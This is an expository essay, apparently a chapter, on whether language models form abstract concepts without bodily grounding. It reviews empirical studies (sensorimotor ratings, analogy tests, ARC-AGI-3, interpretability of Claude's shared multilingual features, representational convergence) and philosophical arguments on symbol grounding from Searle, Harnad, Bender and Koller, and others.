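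The match was weaker for appearance. In another test, people looked at three pictures and chose the odd one out. The model's distances predicted 52% of their choices. Guessing would have predicted 33%, and because people disagreed with one another, the most it could have predicted was about 68%. The model did worst when people chose by colour or texture. People born blind also have gaps in their knowledge of colour.

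Even simple representations of text contain a good deal of sensorimotor information. A word embedding is a list of numbers that a program calculates from the words that tend to appear near a given word. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) reports an attempt to predict human ratings of 2,859 Chinese words from embeddings based only on text. The researchers fitted a statistical model to nine-tenths of the words and used it to predict the ratings of the rest, repeating this until every word had a prediction. The correlation with human ratings averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision. For "breakfast", the model predicted a taste rating of 3.0 out of 5, while people gave it 4.5.

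In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) did something similar for about 34,000 English words and phrases, then tried invented words. They asked 281 students which of several invented words, such as "crilollering", seemed most related to a given sense, such as hearing, or to a given part of the body. The program's predictions correlated reliably with the students' choices for 6 of the 11 senses and body parts.

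These results have the same limitation as decoding of brain activity. A program trained on human ratings can extract information about the senses from the embeddings, but this doesn't show that a language model uses that information when it answers a question.

### Why the studies disagree

The task makes the clearest difference, since the same 21 models did far better at rating words than at listing properties. A rating can also be low because the model hasn't learned how people use the scale. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini on human sensorimotor ratings of English words. The match between its pattern of distances and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72 on a separate test set. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.58.

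Training the model to give ratings raised its score even though it still had no body, so something other than missing experience must have kept its first score so low. Training it to answer questions about sensory features helped much less, which suggests that the rating training may have mostly taught the model to do the rating task. Its higher score therefore isn't good evidence that it acquired a more human concept.

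The results also depend on how accuracy is measured. Gupta and colleagues report that their smallest errors were for taste and smell and conclude that embeddings capture these senses well, yet taste had the lowest correlation in the Chinese study. These results may not conflict, because most words have little to do with taste. In the Chinese study, more than 80% of words had ratings below 1 for taste or smell. If 95 words out of 100 have a rating of zero, a program that predicts zero for every word will have a small average error, but its predictions won't identify the five words about food.

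Researchers also chose different features. A model can correctly place cheetahs among fast animals and still misjudge how much people use their torsos when they experience a flower. The results of Xu, Zhang and colleagues and those of Xu, Peng and colleagues are therefore compatible, although their papers' titles seem to conflict.

Sorting features by sense doesn't necessarily show where a learner could get them. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) found that networks trained only on images predicted people's descriptions of objects about as well as language models did, even for features that a picture doesn't show directly, such as what an object is for.

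### Unlike people but possibly still abstract

None of these studies directly tests whether a model has learned an abstraction. That depends on how the model handles new cases, not on whether it has the same associations as people.

Suppose a researcher asks a person and a language model what the word "majority" brings to mind. The person mentions a crowd and the relief of winning a vote, and the model lists "minority" and "more than half". Their answers would score as very different, but neither answer shows whether the person or the model can tell that seven votes out of twelve are a majority, or that seven beans out of twelve are too. If the model got this right for every kind of thing, including kinds it had never encountered in a question about majorities, it would have the abstraction despite its unusual associations.

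Matching people's ratings doesn't show that a model has abstract concepts either. Researchers publish these ratings online, so the model's training text could have included them. Even if it didn't, the match might come from many separate facts about words, just as the digit-sorting network's success might have come from eight facts about digits.

The differences still matter to the sharing reading. A defender who thinks a concept's content includes all its associations could say that the model's JUSTICE is not the human one, though by that standard two people would rarely share a concept either. The weakness on movement helps the defender more. It suggests that models have trouble with GRASP in particular, or at least with predicting how people experience grasping. This would support a limited claim about bodily concepts, but it would support one about MORE THAN only if models also made the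 wrong comparisons.

### Isolating inherited grounding

Suppose a text-only model does make the right comparisons. To find out what it inherited, researchers could change what the writers of its training text were able to sense. The two imaginary devices that compare quantities would make good writers, because one has a camera and the other has pressure pads:

1. Both devices examine the same trays and write short reports. One reports colours and amounts, and the other reports weights and amounts.
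2. Researchers train two identical language models from scratch, each on the reports from one device.
3. They leave certain amounts, and certain kinds of object, out of every report that compares quantities.
4. They ask both models about colours, about weights, and about the comparisons they left out.

The first model should do better on colours and the second on weights, because each can learn only about what its writer could sense. If both models also made the new comparisons correctly, the concept MORE THAN would have stayed the same despite the difference between the writers' bodies. If they gave different answers about which tray held more, the writer's body would have affected even this concept.

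Researchers could remove sentences that describe sensations or movements from ordinary text and train a model on the rest. They would need to compare it with a model trained on the same text with as many sentences removed at random, since having less text can itself make a model worse. The filtered text would contain traces of sensory information, because lemons would still appear in the same recipes as limes. Collecting text by blind writers wouldn't remove the influence of sight, since blind people learn their words partly from people who can see.

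Any such experiment can show what information a model inherits from its writers, but not whether it also inherits a connection to real beans. Suppose a program that had never observed a tray made up reports with exactly the same statistical patterns as those from the camera device. Training uses only the text, so apart from chance differences the two sets of reports would produce the same model. A model with a connection to real beans would therefore behave just like one without it.

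Some researchers have already controlled the grounding of small models. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained from scratch with separate symbols for a thing in the environment and for the word that names it. The researchers divide the word's probability when the matching thing is present by its probability when another thing is present, then take the logarithm. In an invented example, if "horse" has a probability of 0.20 when a horse is present and 0.05 when a chair is, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. A score of zero would mean that the environment made no difference. The researchers repeat this measurement during training to follow how the connection between the word and the thing develops.

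*Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) instead adds visual information before a model reads any text. It set the starting embeddings of some words using a vision network's responses to pictures of the things they name. The model then trained only on text, with a limit of 10 million words, as did a matched model without the visual start. Traces of the visual information remained at the end of training, and the model did consistently better than the matched one on a test of objects' properties. This is a controlled test of adding visual grounding, but it doesn't vary what the writers of the text could sense, as the experiment with the two devices would.

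## Looking for abstraction inside language models

Researchers can test whether a language model has learned an abstraction by giving it new cases, looking for an internal representation that the cases share, and changing that representation to see whether the model's answers change. They have run all three tests, but rarely on the same concept.

### Alphabets in the wrong order

If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", most people would say that "i j k l" should change to "i j k m", because the last letter moves on by one. GPT-3 could solve many problems like this, but it might have been repeating answers from its training data. *Response* (2023) describes a test in which the prompt begins with a made-up alphabet that starts x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n. If "x y l k" now changes to "x y l w", then "b f z t" should change to "b f z n". A model that finds the rule but falls back on the ordinary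 alphabet will answer "b f z u". A model that has learned the relation NEXT separately from the alphabet should do about equally well with either order.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 both did worse on problems that used rearranged alphabets. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes this to difficulty with counting. Some problems required moving more than one letter along the alphabet, and in an unfamiliar alphabet that means counting positions. When GPT-4 could use a program to count, it solved these problems about as well as people.

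*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes tests using alphabets with up to 20 letters out of place and alphabets made of symbols. The researchers also asked the models which letter or symbol came next, and the models usually got this right. The models could therefore apply NEXT to an order they had never seen, at least one step at a time. If they failed the full problem, the cause was probably something else, plausibly counting.

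OpenAI has since replaced these models several times, so their failures are now history.

### Games without instructions

Newer models have faced a harder test of transfer in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal themselves. People solved all the games, but every leading model scored below 1% at the games' release in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

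The foundation scores each level by dividing the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model used, then squaring the result, up to a maximum of 1. A model that solves a level in twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for it, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%, so the score isn't the percentage of games solved.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the provider's adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and determines what the model can keep from one move to the next. On the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes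 a similar increase for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The adapter mattered more than how much the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning set to "none", 34 percentage points above its best score on the standard harness. So a low score on the standard harness may reflect poor record-keeping more than an inability to find the rules.

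By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score, but its figure for Astra is the one from the adapter, so the new scores aren't comparable with 62.7%. Some other models are far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test of static puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that can find a rule in one kind of puzzle evidently can't always find one in another.

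A model that scores well on unseen games probably hasn't memorised the solutions, but it may have been trained on many similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports Claude Opus 5's results on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre. A model with a general concept of ROTATION and a model with a separate habit for each kind of rotating puzzle could get the same score if the games suited those habits.

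Astra's notes give some idea of how it plays. It invented a shorthand for each game. The entry "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", for example, records changes to two coloured mechanisms. This notation separates an operation from the thing it applies to, much like the structures amodal theorists describe. But Astra might not use the notes to choose its moves. Researchers could test this by changing a length in the notes and seeing whether the next moves change to match.

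### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Researchers have to look at a model's internal activity to find a shared code. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

Individual neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a replacement for part of the model out of 30 million features, which are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others, leaving out those that hardly affected the answer. Such a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by changing the corresponding activity in the original and checking its answers.

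The graphs for the three languages were very similar. One group of features represented smallness, another represented the request for an opposite, and together they activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language, partly from the style of the quotation marks, and helped select "large", "grand" or "大".

The researchers labelled 27 features as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were in the final graph for all three. A feature can be active without having much effect on the answer, so the second figure is a better measure of how much computation the languages shared.

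Lindsey and colleagues also compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. For example, if each version activated 50 features and 40 of these were shared, the result would be 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67. The overlap was greater in the middle of the model than near its input or output. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts.

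### Swapping one feature for another

The researchers then tested whether these features caused Claude's answers. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that tracked the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

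Given the bean example, this is the result we should expect from a shared code. However, the researchers had to raise the synonym features to six times their normal strength. So the experiment shows that these features can control the answer in all three languages, but it is weaker evidence that they normally do so alone. Lindsey and colleagues also say that the graphs their method produces give satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

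Researchers found another shared code in arithmetic. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one of the active features responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. The same feature is active when Claude predicts the end time of an astronomical measurement from its start time and usual length. It is also active when Claude predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

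Nobody had told Claude that these were addition problems. The feature is part of a memorised table of one-digit sums, yet Claude also uses the table on text that looks nothing like a sum, so a learner can memorise part of an ability and still apply it in new settings. The arithmetic also shows why a model's explanation of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it works. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but internally it had estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately.

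### The words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different method, the Jacobian lens, on newer Claude models. For every word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the change in internal activity that would make the model more likely to produce it, then or later, on average over a thousand texts. The method can reveal a concept the model is using but hasn't put into words.

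Researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small". In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When they replaced the activity for "big" and "bigger" with the activity for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long".

Another experiment tested whether Claude uses the same representation for different tasks. Researchers swapped its representation of FRANCE for that of CHINA while it completed sentences about a country's capital, language or continent. If all these tasks use the same representation, a single swap should change every answer to the one for China. For countries, it often did. Across 16 tasks involving countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, or about 40%. At double strength, they worked in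 101.

Countries did best, while number words, which are relevant to the concept MORE THAN, did poorly. The researchers suggest that Claude might handle small numbers outside the part of its activity that the lens picks out, or might represent them there in a way that doesn't match the number words. If either is right, the failures don't show that Claude lacks a shared code for numbers.

A concept can also have more than one role. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the concept SPANISH for FRENCH. Claude then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The information that guided its writing must have been somewhere the swap didn't affect. Someone who tested only one task could therefore miss a shared code or overestimate how widely the model uses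 it.

Anthropic published several invited replies. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss the comparison with theories of consciousness. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which includes a small reproduction on an open model, argues that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. The code for BIG could be shared between languages whether or not Claude has such experiences.

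### Whether the shared code is English

If Claude represents the Chinese answer as "big", it may simply be translating into English rather than using a shared concept. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found evidence for something like this in four open models. They used a simpler lens to read words from the models' middle layers as the models wrote in other languages. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared before the model wrote the word for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English. English equivalents appeared mostly for nouns and verbs, and in two of the models they seldom appeared for grammatical words such as "the".

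Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic by adding a pattern of activity. A researcher can get such a pattern for love, for example, by subtracting the activity for "hate" from the activity for "love". Patterns from English worked best even when the model was writing in another language. They argue that patterns from every language should work about equally well if the models had a universal code.

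But a lens can only output words, and it may show a concept that belongs to no language as the English word most strongly connected to it. Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for largeness often had stronger direct effects on "large" and "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages. They concluded that the features are multilingual but English is the default output. English patterns may also work better for steering because models were trained on much more English and represent it more cleanly.

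Schut and colleagues also found evidence that languages share representations inside a model. They supposed that the model's activity for "the capital of Canada" is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for English, and that the Dutch version has the same part for Ottawa. If so, mixing the two activities should change only the language. When they did this for many capitals, the models' accuracy barely fell. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that very different languages share features for grammatical concepts, and suggests that the languages' common code may consist of concepts rather than English words.

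Other results show that the sharing is incomplete. In *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), interventions on three smaller models had limited effects that varied with the pair of languages. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained only on English with models trained on English and one other language. In all 32 comparisons, adding the second language changed the relations among English concepts more than retraining an English-only model did. The same concept could move in opposite directions depending on the second language.

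So the languages a model learns influence what it associates with a concept, as handedness does in people. But a second language might bring WOLF closer to DANGEROUS without changing which animals the model calls wolves. The swap experiments are limited in a different way, because they show that one model uses the same code for several languages, whereas the sharing reading concerns different minds.

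### Variables for abstract rules

The rearranged alphabets left open whether a model can handle a rule separately from the items it applies to. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for a mechanism that would do this in Llama3-70B, an open model. In the rule ABA, for example, the third item repeats the first, so "cup, tree, cup" and "seven, frog, seven" both follow it even though they share no words.

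The mechanism they found uses attention heads, which are the parts of a model that move information between words. It works in three stages:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads replace each word with a variable that depends on its relations to the other words. "Cup" and "seven" both become A.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables. After several examples of ABA, they predict that A comes after A and B.
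3. In the later layers, retrieval heads look up the word that A stands for in the current example. After "lamp, goat", they retrieve "lamp".

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports similar symbol abstraction heads in a model that the researchers trained themselves. They copied internal activity from a prompt with one rule into a prompt with another, and three heads in the first layer had the expected effect on the answer. For example, suppose one prompt follows ABA and the other follows ABB. If a head carries only the rule, copying its output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should make the model repeat the second word of the current example in the ABA prompt. If it carries words, the model might instead produce a word from the ABB prompt. The researchers also compared patterns of activity to check that the heads represented the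 variable and not the particular word.

This study combines transfer, a shared code and intervention more closely than the others. A is also an amodal symbol in the traditional sense, since it doesn't resemble a cup or a seven. Barsalou objected that nobody had explained how a mind gets from perception to such symbols. This result doesn't address his objection, because the heads' input already consists of words. It does show that training a network to predict text can produce variables that its designers didn't build in. But ABA is a very simple rule, and nobody has shown that a model uses the same heads when it plays ARC-AGI-3.

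### Whether different models converge

A universal abstraction would have to be the same in different learners, so researchers also need to compare models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the hypothesis is that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data, or whether they process words or pictures.

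Researchers can measure convergence by comparing nearest neighbours. Suppose the three concepts closest to LEMON are LIME, ORANGE and GRAPEFRUIT in one model, and LIME, ORANGE and BANANA in another. Two of the three match, so the score for LEMON is about 0.67. They average these scores over many items. Other measures, like representational similarity, compare the whole pattern of distances. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also describes model stitching, which joins parts of two networks to see whether one can use the other's representations.

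*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. But Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), found that larger models can seem more alike because of how similarity is measured. Some measures give higher scores to wider networks even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, and deeper models have more layers that could match by chance.

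The more layers two models have, the more likely it is that some pair will look similar by accident. Suppose any two unrelated layers have a 5% chance of looking similar, independently of the other pairs. Two models with 4 layers each have 16 pairs of layers, so the chance of at least one accidental match is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. With 10 layers each, there are 100 pairs and the chance is over 99%.

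Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by shuffling the items, so that LEMON in one model might be paired with HAMMER in the other, and measuring how much similarity remained. After they corrected for this, larger models still matched each other more closely in which items were nearest neighbours, but the increase in similarity across the whole pattern of distances largely disappeared.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend, so they consider convergence of the whole pattern an open question. Agreement about neighbours is therefore the safer finding, but it is rather weak evidence of a universal abstraction, since "more" and "fewer" can be confused even when the distances match perfectly.

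### What shared training data could explain

Even real convergence might come from shared training data. Suppose two companies train models on the same encyclopaedia of an invented country. Both models will learn that its two largest rivers meet near the capital, and their representations of the rivers may match closely. That match would come from the shared text, since the rivers don't exist.

Shuffling the items wouldn't reveal a shared source. It estimates how much similarity arises by chance, but a shared source produces real similarity that disappears when the items no longer correspond. Comparing a text model with an image model helps only partly, because people choose both what to photograph and what to write about. Shared training could explain why the 21 models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested resembled one another more than they resembled people.

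*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) questions whether convergence between models shows that they are converging on a single underlying reality. It describes a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that produced their observations. For language models, much of that structure comes from human writers, who have similar bodies and interests. Models could agree about MORE THAN because any learner would need that concept, or because people write about quantities in similar ways.

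To separate these explanations, researchers could train some models on the same documents and others on documents with no sources in common. To check that the separation had worked, they could compare the models on conventions that differ between the sources, such as which day begins the week. If models trained on different sources agreed less about these conventions but just as much about quantities, shared documents would be a poor explanation for the latter agreement. It could still arise because humans wrote all the documents, and ruling that out would require writers with different senses, like the two imaginary devices.

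## Deciding whether abstraction without a body counts as meaning

A defender of the argument can accept everything researchers have found inside language models and still reply that structure isn't meaning. Claude's features for smallness and for opposites may work in three languages, but the defender would call them patterns among symbols that mean something only to the people who read them. This reply goes back to two thought experiments that predate language models.

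### The Chinese Room

John Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980. In Harnad's retelling in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), a computer program answers written questions in Chinese so well that nobody can tell its replies from a Chinese speaker's. Searle, who knows no Chinese, then does the program's work by hand. He looks at the shapes of the incoming symbols, follows the rules and sends out other symbols. His replies are perfect, but he doesn't understand them. He concludes that a computer running the program wouldn't understand Chinese either.

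*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) describes some common objections to Searle's Chinese room argument. The systems reply is that the whole room knows Chinese even though the man inside doesn't. Others objected that neural networks don't follow rules the way the man does, and Searle answered by imagining a "Chinese gym" full of people passing symbols around, in which neither the people nor the gym learns what the symbols mean. The robot reply is that the program would understand if it had sensors. According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), Searle thought cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese".

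This last answer makes it hard to use Searle's argument to support the view that bodies provide meaning. If a camera's signals are just more symbols, a robot running a program understands no more than a language model does.

### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad asked the narrower question of how a system's symbols could mean something in their own right, and not only because people interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition would lead to more unknown words. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way, but they already knew another language and a good deal about the world.

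An invented dictionary of five words shows the problem, if we ignore small words such as "not":

- big: not small
- small: not big
- animal: a horse or something like it
- horse: a big animal
- pony: a small horse

Suppose a dictionary defines "big" and "small" by each other, "animal" and "horse" by each other, and "pony" as a small horse. Someone who knows none of these words can look them up forever without learning what they mean, but knowing "big" and "animal" is enough to work out the rest. Knowing only one of those two isn't enough, because each pair is defined separately. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a reader of a real dictionary must already know. Harnad, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), puts the number as low as 1,000.

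In 1990 Harnad proposed that the starting words get their meaning through the senses. The shapes that horses cast on the retina leave copies in the mind, which let a person tell one horse from another. The person also learns which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and names the resulting category. Learning these features is a form of abstraction, so Harnad's theory depends on abstraction.

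By 2025 Harnad was also stressing action. A learner has to find out by trial and error how to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, such as eating only the edible mushrooms. Once it has grounded enough words this way, it can learn the rest from definitions. Harnad thinks a language model can't learn meanings from definitions because it has never grounded any words. He calls its performance cheating, because it recombines text by people whose words were grounded. It can still teach people new words, as a dictionary can, since only the learner's words need grounding.

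The dictionary shows that definitions alone can't supply every meaning, but it doesn't show that only a body can supply the rest. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) treats direct sensorimotor experience as only the probable source. Harnad's view also supports only part of the case against universal abstraction. If he is right, the learning reading is true of words that refer to things. But the sharing reading could still be false, because two robots with different bodies could ground different starting words and then learn the same further words from definitions.

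### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this kind of argument to language models in 2020, using a story that *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both people itself.

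Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail to answer convincingly when asked about objects it had never perceived, for example how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. The prediction therefore looks wrong, although a catapult built from a plausible answer might not work.

Bender and Koller also claimed that the octopus's messages have no meaning for it. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate. If the octopus only continues a pattern and intends nothing by "coconut", its messages are meaningless on this definition, even if the castaways find them useful.

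Gomes and Shyam (2024) reply in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* that knowing about something doesn't require direct contact with it. What people already know can be evidence for something new, just as sight or touch can, and people have been writing down what they know for centuries. But a critic can answer that text is evidence only for a reader who already understands some of it, which is Harnad's point about the dictionary.

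Coelho Mollo and Millière reply with another thought experiment. Suppose implants record everything millions of people perceive and every movement they make, and engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of a recording. The network has far more sensory and motor data than the octopus but no more direct contact with coconuts, because it only predicts how recordings of people's lives continue. So if the octopus means nothing by "coconut", a lack of sensory data can't be the whole reason. Harnad could accept this, since the network never acts on a coconut and then finds out whether it did the right thing.

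### Meaning as relations among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that meaning lies largely in relations among concepts. On this view, a system with the right relations has much of a concept's meaning even if it can't point to an example. Anyone who understands "larger", for example, can infer that if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C. Understanding the logical word "and" may consist entirely of knowing which inferences it allows.

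Text contains many of these relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with the numbers that produce those colours on a screen, such as 255, 0, 0 for red. GPT-3 then did well at giving the numbers for other colour names, although it may have seen some of these codes in its training text.

The usual objection is that relations don't determine what they relate, as with the three towns whose distances matched those among a cup, a mug and a spoon. Suppose six colours are equally spaced around a wheel in the order red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple. If we moved every name one place round, "red" would name orange and "orange" would name yellow, but the distances between the names would stay the same. We can turn the names to six positions and run them in either direction, so there are 12 ways to attach them without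 changing the distances. Pointing to something red leaves two of these, and pointing to something orange as well leaves one.

RED is also related to blood, tomatoes and stop signs, and these relations rule out most of the 12. But "blood" and "tomato" are words too, so the objection applies again to the whole network of words. The mathematician Max Newman made the general point in 1928. Anyone can put any three objects in a row, so if all we know is that some part of the world has the same structure as three concepts in a row, we know only that the world contains at least three objects. A few connections to the right things may be enough to fix the rest, as the wheel and Harnad's small starting vocabulary both suggest.

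### Reference through causes and training

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for these connections in a model's history. They distinguish five relations that researchers call grounding, which connect a word to the thing it refers to, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, or to a store of facts. They argue that only a connection to the thing itself solves the problem. Linking "dog" to a mental image of a dog doesn't explain what makes the image an image of a dog. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, considers the problem unsolved but agrees about which kind of grounding matters.

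*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026, final version) gives two conditions for reference. A system's internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because carrying that information isn't smoke's function. Some neurons in the visual system do have the function of detecting edges, so if one fires when there is no edge, the firing is an error.

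Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both conditions. The models' training text carries information about the world because the people who wrote it had dealt with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it because others have. For the second condition, they rely mainly on the later training stage where people rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true. This training favours internal states that help produce true answers, which gives those states a function that depends on the facts.

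A weakness of this argument is that raters can only reward what they believe. Where they are wrong, a state that tracked their opinions would survive training as well as one that tracked the facts. Training on problems whose answers a computer can check would avoid this difficulty, but only for some subjects.

In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model may sometimes acquire reference from prediction alone. For example, models that learn to predict legal moves in a board game develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. If engineers attach a language model to a robot and use it only to turn commands into movements, its words gain no new reference. A model whose training connects what it sees with what it does and whether it succeeds is a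 more interesting case.

One reader, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they work, so the same reasoning might apply to those. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller represents temperature, because they say content doesn't require understanding or consciousness. But many people would want "meaning" to require more than reference.

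Under their theory, a model's history also matters in a way that tests of the model can't reveal. If two identical models had been trained, one on the camera device's reports and the other on invented reports, only the first would have states that carry information about real beans.

### Feedback without a body

Harnad requires a learner to act and be corrected, but this doesn't obviously take a physical body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define embodiment as presence in physical space and grounding as giving symbols consistent values based on things outside them. They take intelligence to consist of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction doesn't need grounding and that the other three need grounding but not a body.

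Their example is an agent that has to earn money on the internet. It can write software, offer it for sale and see which products earn the most. Its mistakes have consequences, and it can change what it does next. It could learn by trial and error which files are safe to delete, so it might ground DELETED in something like Harnad's sense.

Whether it could ground HORSE is less clear. Researchers could check whether the words such an agent can ground break every circle in a dictionary, as "big" and "animal" do in the small one. If they don't, the agent couldn't learn the remaining words from definitions alone. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that different definitions could lead to different conclusions. For example, they exclude physical intuition from intelligence, but a defender of embodiment would probably include it.

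### Abstractions that people get from language

In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan et al. (2026) question how much people themselves get from their bodies. They argue that a vocabulary is a store of abstractions that earlier speakers discovered, and that learning these is much easier than inventing them. Few people could invent number words, for example, but nearly everyone learns them. People who have no number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live among people who count.

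They also cite people who lose language after a stroke and then have trouble attending to one feature at a time, for example when judging that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. A stroke can damage more than language, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. But experiments on healthy people support the same conclusion, because interfering with language makes it harder for them to learn rules.

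If Lupyan et al. are right, a person and a language model both get many of their abstractions from other people's words. But the person learns those words while seeing and touching things, so the similarity doesn't show that text alone is enough for meaning. Lupyan et al. also describe what a model learns from text as the world seen through human eyes, which fits the suggestion that models agree with one another because people wrote their training text.

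### RED, PRIME NUMBER and JUSTICE

The table applies four of these views to a model that has only read text. Some entries are inferences from the theories, because their supporters don't discuss all three concepts.

| View | RED | PRIME NUMBER | JUSTICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Has sentences about red things, but can't pick one out | Has the definition, but hasn't grounded "number" or "divide" | Has descriptions of just acts, but has never had to treat just and unfair acts differently |
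| Piantadosi and Hill | Has the relations to other colours and to red things, but lacks any part of the meaning that isn't relational | Has nearly everything, if it makes the right inferences | Has much of it, if it makes the right inferences |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Can refer to red through writers who saw it, but lacks links to sight | Relations may be enough, as they are for "and" | Can refer to what people call justice, if training selected for tracking it |
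| Lupyan et al. | Has the relations that people put into words, but no experience of its own | Has an abstraction that people also get from language | Has a category that earlier speakers developed, but hasn't lived in a society |

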